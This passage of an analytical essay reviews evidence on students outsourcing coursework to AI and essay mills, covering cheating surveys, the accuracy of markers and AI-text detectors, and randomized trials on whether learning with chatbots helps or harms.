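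An earlier experiment in Vietnam gave similar results. In Nguyen and Goto's *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (2024), 9.6% of students admitted cheating with ChatGPT when asked directly, while the estimate from a list experiment was 23.7%. They collected their data in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, according to *Research* in the newsletter The Cheat Sheet. The newsletter also reports that 22.5% of the students said openly that they intended to cheat with ChatGPT, more than twice the share who admitted having done so. Students were apparently more afraid to admit that they had cheated than that they planned to.

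Part of the gap in the British survey may come from the answer options rather than from fear. Students asked directly could also answer that they had used AI but didn't know whether it was cheating, and 9.4% did. Students given the list had no such option. If all the unsure students had counted the statement as true, the direct figure would have risen to about 18%.

### The American study and differences between students

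The largest study so far appeared in *Science* in May 2026. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American research universities and asked them indirectly about cheating. Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the university, reports that at least 9% of the students who used AI had cheated with it. About two-thirds of respondents used AI, so 9% of users is roughly 6% of all students.

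Among students who used AI monthly, 7% had cheated, compared with 26% of daily users. Chirikov says the survey can't show whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more.

The students answered the survey in spring 2024, and Chirikov told Kapoor that it already feels like it is "from a past life". He also calls the figures conservative, because students could only report use that they recognised as forbidden. Many more students now use AI, so the overall rate may well have risen, but it may not have risen in proportion to use, since people who took up AI later may be less inclined to cheat than early users.

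Non-STEM students cheated with AI more than STEM students, and the rate among biology students was only 5%. Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell, who work in life sciences at Arizona State University, dispute what this means in Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026). The survey asked whether students had submitted AI-generated content as their own. Large biology courses rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, and a student who has a chatbot answer them for homework could truthfully answer no, even though she has missed the practice. According to The Cheat Sheet, Nguyen and Goto found little difference between fields in Vietnam. The American figures are therefore weak evidence that future scientists and doctors do more of their own coursework than future journalists.

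Language seems to matter more consistently. Curtis found that students were three times as likely to admit to contract cheating if English was not their first language. Some of that difference could come from their willingness to admit it, but students writing in a second language also have an obvious reason to want help.

### The surveys of 2026 and permitted use

The highest figures come from surveys that counted any use of AI. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 full-time British undergraduates in December 2025 for *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, and 94% said they had used AI to help with assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. The students also said which uses they considered acceptable.

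| Use of AI for assessed work | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Suggesting ideas for research | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring the student's thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Writing text that the student then edits | 25% | 23% |
| Writing text that goes in directly | 12% | 15% |

Most of these students had not outsourced their assignments in the ordinary sense. A student who asks a chatbot to explain standard deviation and then does the problem herself has had something like a tutorial. The practice in the last row comes closest to outsourcing, and it has grown quickly, from 3% in the first survey to 8% and then 12%. Students' views have also changed, since only 6% had called this practice acceptable a year earlier.

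The rows in between are harder to classify, and students classify them inconsistently. In Newton's survey, one respondent who had used AI to turn research notes into a first draft called it cheating, while another who had used it to paraphrase an essay called that legitimate. Respondents mentioned planning and getting started most often, in 44 comments, compared with 29 about having AI write most of the assignment. Planning is part of what an essay is meant to teach, whether or not the rules let a student hand it over.

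Permitted use of AI may reduce practice more than cheating does, because it is so common. Suppose 10% of students cheat and lose a fifth of their practice, while 60% use AI within the rules and lose a twentieth. Cheating then removes 2% of the total practice across all students, and permitted use removes 3%. These numbers are invented, and some permitted use surely helps students learn, but a survey that covers only cheating would miss the larger loss in this example.

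Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) describes a study of more than 6,000 students at seven UK universities, in which 32% said they did not use AI for their studies. Stephenson and Armstrong's figure of 94% may be higher partly because they offered a list of specific uses, including searching the internet, and students who tick that box may not think of themselves as AI users. In the seven-university study, 67% of those who used AI said they would not if told not to, and 5.2% of habitual users said they used it "most of the time" or "always" even when they knew it was forbidden.

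All these answers depend on students' honesty, and students have reasons to be wary. *Students use AI extensively but more than half fear accusations of cheating* (Birk, 2026) reports that most students at Aalborg University in Denmark see AI as a help in understanding the syllabus and developing ideas. *Artificial Integrity*, a preregistered study of 81 American undergraduates, asked about AI use and also looked for signs of it. It classed between 41% and 70% of them as using AI in a concerning way, depending on which signs it counted. The sample was small and came from a single university.

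### From a share of students to a share of coursework

Most of these figures count students who have done something at least once. Suppose 1,000 students have 30 assignments each, and 100 of the students have outsourced work. A survey would report 10%, however many assignments they outsourced. If each of those 100 students outsourced one assignment, that is 100 of 30,000 assignments, or 0.3%. If each outsourced half their assignments, it is 1,500, or 5%.

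The distribution of outsourced work also matters. If all 1,000 students share those 1,500 assignments, a survey would show that everyone has outsourced work, yet each student has missed only one or two assignments' worth of practice. If 100 students account for all of them, the survey figure falls to 10%, but those students have missed half of their practice and may be unable to do the work at all. The second case is probably worse for the supply of overseers.

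Some evidence suggests that outsourcing is concentrated among certain students. Newton cites reports that most students who engage in contract cheating do it repeatedly, though he had to count every frequency as a single "yes" because the studies used different scales. The 5.2% of habitual users who mostly or always ignore a ban on AI are a better guide to heavy outsourcing than any count of students who have ever done it, although even they may hand over only part of each assignment.

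In Newton's British survey, students estimated that written coursework made up 52% of their assessment over the previous year and unsupervised online exams another 28%, so AI could in principle have done about 80% of it. Records of students' behaviour, such as traces of AI use on a mathematics platform, are a better way than surveys to measure how much it actually did. Surveys suggest that forbidden use of AI is common, with most estimates between 5% and 25% of students. Premise 2 says that students outsource *much* of their coursework, which is plausible for a minority and unproven for the rest.

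### Whether AI has replaced paid essay services

The figures for bought essays and for AI use cannot simply be added, because some students who once paid a writer now use a chatbot. Thomas Lancaster, who helped coin the term "contract cheating", expected this shift early on. He told Williams, in *Essay mills ‘under threat from rise of ChatGPT’*, that he saw ChatGPT as a turning point.

Web traffic data mostly support his view. *Contract Cheating Websites In Spain (2019–2024)*, by Comas Forgas, Vallespir Adillón and colleagues, followed 44 Spanish sites and found that visits from search engines surged during the pandemic and declined from 2023, as AI tools spread. An earlier analysis of 63 sites, *Contract Cheating Websites in Spain* (2025), emphasised growth between 2021 and 2023, so it is a little unclear when the decline began. Carrigan's *Have LLMs destroyed essay mills?* cites data from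 Joseph Thibault in which traffic to essay mills has fallen a long way without disappearing, while traffic to AI writing services for students has jumped. The homework-help site Chegg lost 61% of its web visits in a year, according to estimates that PPC Land reported in 2026.

Figures for actual orders, as opposed to website visits, are scarce. The marketing blog PropellerAds gives them for one website that referred students to essay sellers. The site had about 418,000 clicks in 2022 and 403,000 in 2023, but orders fell from 2,035 to 287. This is weak evidence because it covers one site and comes through a marketing firm, but an 86% drop on nearly the same traffic is hard to attribute to chance. Some students who still buy essays may be getting AI-written work, since Carrigan suspects that hired writers now use chatbots themselves.

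Between 2023 and 2024, recorded contract cheating cases fell at one Australian university and rose at another. The University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2025) recorded 530 cases of AI misuse in 2024, up from 166 the year before, while contract cheating cases fell by 43%, according to *UNSW's rising academic misconduct* in the student publication Noise at UNSW. At Deakin University in Victoria, contract cheating cases rose from 969 to 1,179 over the same period. Deakin's *Student Academic Integrity 2024 Annual Report* includes 427 cases involving AI in that total and attributes the increase to new detection technology. Better detection can raise case counts even if students' behavior doesn't change.

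## Tests of whether outsourced work can be detected

Deakin's case numbers rose when its detection technology improved, but case counts cannshow how much outsourcing a university misses, because nobody knows how much there is. To test premise 3, the claim that most outsourcing goes undetected, researchers plant work of known origin among genuine student work and see how much of it markers or software identify. Detection can fail by missing outsourced work or by flagging honest work. The share of honest work wrongly flagged is the false positive rate.

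### Markers and bought essays

Markers who have no reason to look for bought essays seem to miss nearly all of them. *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018), by Phillip Dawson and Wendy Sutherland-Smith of Deakin University, describes two small experiments. In a 2016 study by Lines, markers graded 26 history assignments from essay-writing websites without any mention of contract cheating. They suspected nothing, and most of the assignments passed. Medway, Roper and Gillooly gave two bought assignments to ten markers, none of whom noticed that either was bought.

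Markers detect outsourced work much better when they are asked to look for it. In a pilot study, *Can markers detect contract cheating?*, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018) gave seven experienced markers the same 20 psychology assignments, six of which the researchers had bought. The markers caught 62% of the bought work and wrongly flagged 4% of the honest work. With so few markers, the true detection rate could be from 46% to 76%.

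The training study was larger, with fifteen markers in marketing, genetics, psychology and nutrition. Each judged 20 assignments from their own course, six of which were again bought. They then attended a three-hour workshop, where they argued over four of the assignments that had caused the most mistakes, learned which ones were bought, and drew up a list of warning signs. Afterwards they judged 20 new assignments. Detection rose from 58% to 82%, and false positives fell from 17% to 13%, though the fall in false positives could be due to chance.

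The workshop may not explain all of the improvement. No comparison group skipped it, so the markers may have improved simply because they had already practised on 20 assignments. Results also varied widely between subjects. The two marketing markers went from catching a third of the bought work to catching all of it. All 15 markers knew that the pile contained bought work, which a marker grading 200 ordinary scripts would not know.

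### Comparing a student's work with her earlier work

Text-matching software does little to detect bought essays, because they are newly written. Of the 26 assignments Lines bought, 23 looked acceptable when checked with Turnitin, a widely used text-matching program. Some essay sites offer customers the Turnitin report as a selling point.

Another approach is to compare the submission with the student's own earlier work. Habits such as sentence length, punctuation and favourite words tend to persist between essays, so a sudden change may mean that someone else wrote it. Dawson, Sutherland-Smith and Ricksen (2019), in *Can software improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?*, tested an early version of a Turnitin tool that makes this comparison. Twenty-four markers each judged 20 assignments, six of which were bought, then read the tool's reports and could change their minds.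 Their detection rate rose from 48% to 59%, with no significant change in false positives.

The comparison only works if the student wrote the earlier essays. A new student has none on file, and if a student has outsourced since her first week, the essays on file are other people's work. Honest students' writing may also change over the course of a degree.

AI models can now recognise some authors without writing samples to compare. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. It named the right reviewer for 55% of them from the text alone. But its success depends on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. A related model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly attributed none of 91 stories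 by authors it didn't know. Most undergraduates have published far too little for this to work on them. Giving a model several of a student's earlier essays might work better, but Desai and colleagues did not test that.

### AI answers in blind marking

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of whether markers notice AI-written text, carried out at the University of Reading in summer 2023. The researchers created accounts for 33 fictitious students and, without the markers' knowledge, submitted 63 unedited GPT-4 answers to take-home psychology exams alongside 1,134 submissions from real students. The markers flagged four of the 63 (6%) and mentioned AI in only two of those cases.

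The AI answers also scored about half a degree classification higher than the real students' on average. They did worse than most students' answers in the only final-year module, though just three AI answers were submitted there. The exam software had no AI detector at the time, and staff had received only general advice on spotting misconduct. The study therefore shows how unprepared markers handled answers from a 2023 model, and both the models and the markers have changed since.

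More recent tests don't suggest that markers have become good at detecting outsourced work. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), graders unknowingly marked lightly edited AI solutions. One had been suspicious while grading, but the others said they couldn't tell the AI solutions from students' work even after the researchers revealed which were which. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of graduate coursework by Deans and colleagues in which experts judging work in their own fields were only marginally better than chance at spotting ChatGPT's work.

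Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at an American master's programme to judge up to 100 real application essays, half of which a detector had classified as AI-written. Shown one essay of each kind, the officers would have picked out the AI-written one about 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. Because the labels came from the detector, the 70% measures the officers' agreement with it.

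Familiarity with AI writing may help people detect it more than knowledge of the subject does. eSchool News' *AI detection software varies in effectiveness* (2025) describes a contest between five automated detectors and five people experienced in using AI and analysing language. Only one detector, Pangram, beat all five people. A university could perhaps train its markers to recognise AI writing, but it would have to keep retraining them as the models change.

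### How AI detectors score text and how often they are wrong

A detector gives each text a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation, outlines how three commercial products produce this score. GPTZero measures how surprising the words are and how much that varies through the text. For example, "delicious" would be much more surprising than "significant" after "the results were statistically". Language models predict likely words, so their prose tends to have fewer surprises than a person's. Pangram and Originality.ai instead train classifiers to tell human and AI writing apart, using many examples of each. Pangram also repeatedly retrains its classifier on the human texts that are hardest for it to classify, to reduce false positives.

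Raising the score at which a detector flags text as AI-written protects honest writers but lets more AI text through. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution decide the highest false positive rate it will accept, set each detector's threshold accordingly, and compare how much AI text each one misses. They tested detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and on AI-written counterparts. Pangram made almost no errors of either kind. GPTZero and Originality.ai did fairly well except on very short texts. An open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of the human text as AI-written, according to BFI's research brief *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). Lecturers' opinions of AI detectors may therefore depend a good deal on which ones they have tried.

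Several tests from 2026 also favour the best detectors. Desai and colleagues used documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used scientific abstracts, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used web pages. Isley and colleagues ran two detectors on applications from before ChatGPT, when almost nobody could have used AI.

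| Test | Detector | Human writing wrongly flagged | AI writing missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0 of 495 passages | 0 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0 of 495 passages | 2 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 passages | 1 of 297 |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram | 0 of 9,687 documents | 3% |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 documents | 3% |
| Isley and colleagues | GPTZero | 0.8% of applicants | unknown |
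| Isley and colleagues | Pangram | 0.3% of applicants | unknown |
| *Large Language Model Turnover* | Pangram | 1 of 5,000 abstracts | 27% to 45%, all AI-rewritten |
| *The uneven rise* | Pangram | 2 of 20,100 web pages | 29%, all non-English |

The researchers simply asked Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model, who had written each text. That approach would not have worked until recently. In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who wrote the prose only 55% of the time.

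One of Desai's co-authors works for Pangram, and GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access. But different groups tested different kinds of writing, and the false positive rates were low in every test. The best detectors very rarely flag unassisted human prose in English as AI-written.

This is less certain for what people write now. Most of the human texts predate ChatGPT, because researchers can't be sure that a person wrote later ones. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts. Neither detector flagged any from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 15% of those from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 9%. Among these recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. The data can't show whether many theologians now use AI or their prose resembles AI writing.

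Detectors' results for non-native English writers have improved. Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that the detectors of the time were biased against these writers. Isley and colleagues checked the applications from before ChatGPT for the same bias and found no higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. But these people were applying to a competitive American programme, so their English was probably better than that of many students who write in a second language.

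### Rewritten and polished text

Rewriting AI text makes it harder to detect. When Epoch AI tested AI passages written in a less typical style, the three detectors missed 10%, 11% and 18% of them, and about a quarter or more of those on scientific subjects. In *Large Language Model Turnover*, an AI rewrote human-written abstracts, and the number Pangram missed depended strongly on which version of the AI was used. A detector that works well in September may therefore do worse by the spring exams, even if the university changes nothing.

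Software sold to disguise AI text can defeat detectors almost completely. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero caught fewer than 4% of AI-written or AI-revised abstracts after such a program had processed them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas tested a different program, and Pangram caught nearly all of the text it had disguised. Neither result is likely to last, because developers keep updating both the detectors and the disguising software. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the disguised abstracts still made sense, so a student who used the program might escape detection but get a poor mark.

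When Karr and colleagues had an AI revise the wording of published abstracts, the same detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results, depending on the product and the period. The AI had done more than correct grammar, so a strict university might want such work flagged. But a student who does her own analysis and has a chatbot improve her English is more likely to be caught than one who has it write everything and then disguises the result. Non-native writers have the most reason to ask for help with their English, so they could face more accusations even if detectors flag their unaided writing no more often than other people's.

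The share of AI-written work a detector catches depends on what students do with the text. If students hand in 50 AI-written essays unchanged and run another 50 through disguising software, a detector that catches 97% of the first group and 4% of the second finds about 50 of the 100. Many students do neither. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, editing AI text was about twice as common as handing it in unchanged. The detection rate for text edited by hand is probably somewhere between 4% and 97%.

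Even a perfectly accurate AI detector would not flag an essay that a hired person wrote without AI. The detector tests above all used prose, so they did not measure how well detectors work on computer programs, calculations or multiple-choice answers, which make up much of the homework in technical subjects.

### What a flag is worth

A lecturer with a flagged essay needs to know how likely it is that the flag is right. This depends on the detector's accuracy and also on how common outsourcing is, known as the base rate. If *p* is the share of essays that students outsource, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

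share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 100 of 1,000 students outsource an essay and a detector catches 80 of them, its false positive rate determines what share of the accused students are innocent. At a rate of 1%, the detector also flags 9 of the 900 honest students, so 9 of the 89 accused, or about 10%, are innocent. At 5%, it flags 45 honest students, so 45 of the 125 accused, or 36%, are innocent.

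The table applies the same calculation to Dawson and Sutherland-Smith's markers.

| Who or what checks the 1,000 essays | Outsourced essays flagged (of 100) | Honest essays flagged (of 900) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, 0.01% false positives | 80 | fewer than 1 | 99.9% |
| Detector, 1% false positives | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| Detector, 5% false positives | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Markers before training | 58 | 153 | 27% |
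| Markers after training | 82 | 117 | 41% |

In the training study, 59% of the markers' flags were right before the workshop and 73% after it. Those figures are higher because the researchers arranged for 30% of the assignments to be bought, so that they would have enough to study. If the real share is closer to 10%, most of the trained markers' flags would be wrong. Markers would probably become more cautious if they saw less cheating, so the real figures may not be as bad as those in the table.

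False positives also accumulate over a degree, so a rate that seems negligible for one essay can be intolerable for a university that screens everything. If a detector with a 1% false positive rate screens 30 essays by an honest student, the student has about a 26% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. At a 0.01% rate, the chance is about 0.3%.

### Suspicion and proof

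A flag gives a university grounds for suspicion, but a misconduct case needs evidence that the student can examine and answer. A lecturer can show the source of a copied essay, but for a bought or AI-written one there is usually only a score or a marker's judgment. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith point out that their markers had to make a decision but didn't have to build a case for it, which can be almost impossible even when the marker is certain. They cite a survey of 916 Australian academics, two-thirds of whom had suspected contract cheating at least once, and think the difficulty of proof is probably the main reason staff sometimes don't pursue it. For premise 3, those cases are hardly different from undetected ones, since the student keeps the grade.

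Detectors can also contradict each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran 1,000 articles through both Pangram and GPTZero, which disagreed on 118. Pangram classified 108 of those as AI while GPTZero classified them as human. A student facing a hearing over such a text could submit a reputable detector's report in her defence.

Cheaper detection tools can be far worse. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), researchers ran 36 students' submissions through two popular checkers. The two scores for the same text differed by 26 percentage points on average and by as much as 80. The researchers abandoned the software and relied on an expert, who suspected one student of outsourcing the work. The student confirmed this, but it is unknown whether any of the other 35 had done the same.

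Patrick Traynor, whose team at the University of Florida tested commercial detectors, opposes any use of them to decide cases. "People's careers are on the line here," he says in FICS's *Commercial AI text detectors lack robustness for high stakes environments* (2026). Karr and colleagues would allow a score as one piece of evidence alongside drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation of the work. The Office for Students, England's regulator, concludes in *Making AI work for students* (2026) that detection tools aren't consistently reliable.

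Dawson and Sutherland-Smith suggest an oral examination when a marker suspects contract cheating, though they worry about how students with English as a second language would fare. A student could also study the essay she bought and answer every question about it.

### Whether the student learned anything

Premise 3 is too broad. It seems right for bought essays under ordinary marking, and for AI text when the university uses no good detector or students disguise the text. It is probably wrong for unedited AI text at a university that screens all submissions with one of the best detectors and acts on the flags. Even a perfect detector would show only who wrote the text, but the supply of overseers depends on what students know.

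Newer models can also judge whether a person or an AI came up with a text's ideas. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 did this correctly for 97% of a sample of 860 documents. Other models were much less reliable when a person had written up an AI's ideas in their own words, and Gemini 4 Argon identified only 30% of such texts. This kind of detection could help a lecturer find a student who rewrote a chatbot's argument from start to finish, but it wouldn't show whether the student had come to understand the argument while rewriting it.

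Detecting AI-written text doesn't show whether a student learned the material. A good detector would flag a statistics report written by a chatbot, even if the student then spent the evening working through it until she could do the next one herself. It would clear a report that a student wrote himself by following a friend's instructions, even if he understood none of it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) measures AI use and learning separately, using Pangram to estimate how much of each essay was AI-written and tests to measure what the students had learned.

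## Randomized experiments on learning with AI

The strongest evidence on premise 4, that students who outsource coursework don't learn what it should teach them, comes from randomized experiments. Researchers randomly choose who may use AI for a task and later test everyone without it. In some experiments the groups with AI learned less, and in others they learned more.

### Answers and hints

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Their working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils worked through practice problems and sat an exam on closely similar ones without books or computers.

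The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some classes had just their textbooks and notes. Others had a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had a tutor built on the same model. The tutor gave hints instead of answers, and it had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes from the teachers.

| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without AI |
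|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, a loss of about five marks out of 100, with a margin of error from roughly one to ten. The tutor more than doubled practice scores, and pupils who used it did about as well on the exam as pupils who had only their books. The margin of error for that exam comparison runs from a loss of three marks to a gain of two.

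The chatbot might have harmed pupils by misleading them or by doing their thinking for them. Pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the chatbot's reply was right only 51% of the time. Pupils did much worse in practice on the problems where its reasoning tended to be faulty, but the faulty reasoning made little difference to how they did on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues therefore think the main harm came from pupils using the chatbot as a "crutch". That seems right, though the comparison with the tutor can't separate the two explanations, because the tutor both withheld the solutions and had correct ones to work from.

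In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 American adults online for three short trials and gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-5. To prevent wrong answers, the researchers supplied the assistant with each problem's solution, which participants could get by typing "answer?". After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

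| Last three problems, without AI | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first trial is probably too large. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but participants with the assistant could reach three by copying. This excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second trial, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone had access to AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

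The skipping matters because people learning a hard subject often get stuck. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds makes unaided work feel harder, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of. The trials didn't test either explanation. Participants earned the same pay however they answered, so a student with a grade at stake would probably skip less. Nearly everyone in the second trial could already do simple fractions, and a quarter of an hour with an assistant is very unlikely to have erased that skill, so missed practice and reduced effort are likelier causes of the results.

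AI that helps people do the work themselves has a better record. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly gave 274 people hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors or no hints while they worked on mathematics problems. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the two hint groups did not differ significantly. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) combined AI help with a rule that pupils must get three answers in a row right. Pupils made marginally significant gains on a later test, mostly on material they had practised.

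The largest effect comes from a trial in which the AI did none of the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites an experiment by Kumar and others in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI judged and coached them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. A gain of one standard deviation would lift an average person above about 84% of comparable people.

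### When study time is held equal

Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes of Middlebury College found that even an ordinary chatbot could help. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. About half could use AI. Everyone then took a test without it, and a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI. Nobody had told them to expect more tests, and none reported studying for one.

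On the first test, students who'd had access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) above the control group's average of 56.3%. A gain of that size would lift an average student above about 61% of the control group. A week later, they scored 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) above the control group's 50.0%. This second result is less certain, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if AI made no difference.

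Some of the first gain came from cheating on the test. More students in the AI group admitted breaking the test's rules, and excluding everyone who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Neither students nor proctors reported any violations on the second test a week later, so cheating is less likely to have inflated the smaller gain found there.

About 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so. If permission raised scores only by leading students to use AI, those who used it gained an average of about 7.2 ÷ 0.7, or roughly 10 points, on the first test.

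The two groups spent about the same total time, but the AI group spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes explain the result with a model in which AI has two opposing effects. A student who can ask the AI questions learns more from each minute of reading. But if she lets the AI write the essay, her own reading and writing no longer improve it, so she has less reason to do either. In this experiment, the first effect was stronger on average.

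It may not be stronger at home, where a student who finishes her homework in ten minutes can go out. Students in the laboratory had little else to do with the time AI saved them. Contractor and Reyes say their result doesn't imply that widespread AI use will raise learning. They cite research by Strömberg and others on Chinese secondary pupils, in which AI use lowered exam marks mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on their homework as non-users scored the same as non-users. The fastest finishers may also have cared least about the subject, but the pattern fits the fall in study time that Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found on a mathematics platform.

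Study time can't be the whole explanation, because the Turkish sessions also had a fixed length. The tasks differed too. A pupil can copy the answer to a practice problem without following any of the steps, but she has to carry out those steps herself in the exam. The Middlebury tests covered facts and concepts, which a chatbot explains well, and even a student who only skims an AI's essay on gene editing will pick up some of them. By this reasoning, AI would do more harm in courses that teach a procedure than in courses that mainly convey information, though no trial has compared the two directly.

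Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other trials and found that, when tested without AI, learners who had previously had access to it scored an average of 0.19 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. This is evidence against the view that AI generally prevents learning. However, many experiments use tools adapted for teaching, and a student who wants an assignment done will not choose one of those. Published results may also be more positive than unpublished ones. Fan cites a review of AI in mathematics education that found substantial publication bias, and another in which only 21% of 56 studies were large enough to detect the effects they tested for.

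### How people chose to use the tool

Most of the Middlebury students with access to AI used it as a tutor or not at all, so access is not the same as outsourcing. Contractor and Reyes had an assistant read the chat logs and sort the users by what they asked for. About 61% of users worked with the AI, mainly by getting it to explain things, 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both.

The students who had AI do the work came closest to outsourcing their coursework. Graders rated their first essays 1.50 standard deviations above the control group's, but the essays they wrote a week later, without AI, were 0.14 standard deviations below. On the second test, they scored 0.24 standard deviations below the control group, while students who had used AI for explanations scored 0.24 above it.

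Premise 4 predicts this result, but 9% of about 70 users is only six students, so their lower test score could easily be due to chance. They also chose how to use the AI, and students who hand an essay over to it in a laboratory may be ones who wouldn't have learned much anyway.

The second fractions trial shows how much such choices can mislead. Of the participants who had the assistant, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers, 27% for hints or clarification, and 12% not at all. When working without it, those who had used it for answers solved 65% of the problems, those who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who had not used it solved 89%. The control group, which never had an assistant, solved 77%.

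People who ignored the assistant outscored the control group by 12 points, although both groups had worked on fractions without help. They must have been keener or more able to begin with, even though the groups had scored about the same on the three-question pretest. A similar difference could explain some or all of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

Fan distinguishes the condition that researchers assign, such as a chatbot that gives answers or one that gives hints, from how much of the thinking the learner then does. Summaries of this research often conflate the two. Researchers can randomize the condition but have only observed the learner's share of the thinking, because a pupil can click through hints without thinking about them.

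Contractor and Reyes list six experiments that randomized ways of steering learners towards doing more of the work themselves. These included the Turkish tutor, a structured series of prompts and a requirement to take notes. In four of the six experiments, these methods raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In a fifth, by Bassner and others, learners gained no more from a tutor designed to support learning than from ordinary ChatGPT.

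The sixth experiment, by Franco and others, is the biggest problem for the theory. Written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the AI, but their exam scores did not rise. Students who copied and pasted heavily scored below the control group's average. If pasting had caused those low scores, reducing it should have helped. Perhaps the guidance changed students' behavior too little, or perhaps the students who pasted heavily would have done badly anyway.

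Withholding answers can also leave beginners with hints they can't act on. Fan describes a semester-long trial of 329 students by Alsaiari and others. Students who got direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who got only questions to reflect on. The trial didn't measure how well students later worked unaided.

Students can't reliably tell which kind of use is helping them. The Turkish pupils who had the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who had the tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam. At Middlebury, students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have added 25.5 points to their second test score, over six times the real effect. Students who had access to AI guessed 3.0 points, which was close to the real effect.

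### The skills a code reviewer needs

Few of these trials measured anything an overseer does. Shen and Tamkin came closer by testing programmers on skills needed to check AI-written code. In their trial, 52 developers, most with at least four years' experience, completed two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

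The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group was about two minutes faster, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so its lower scores can't be due to a large cut in study time.

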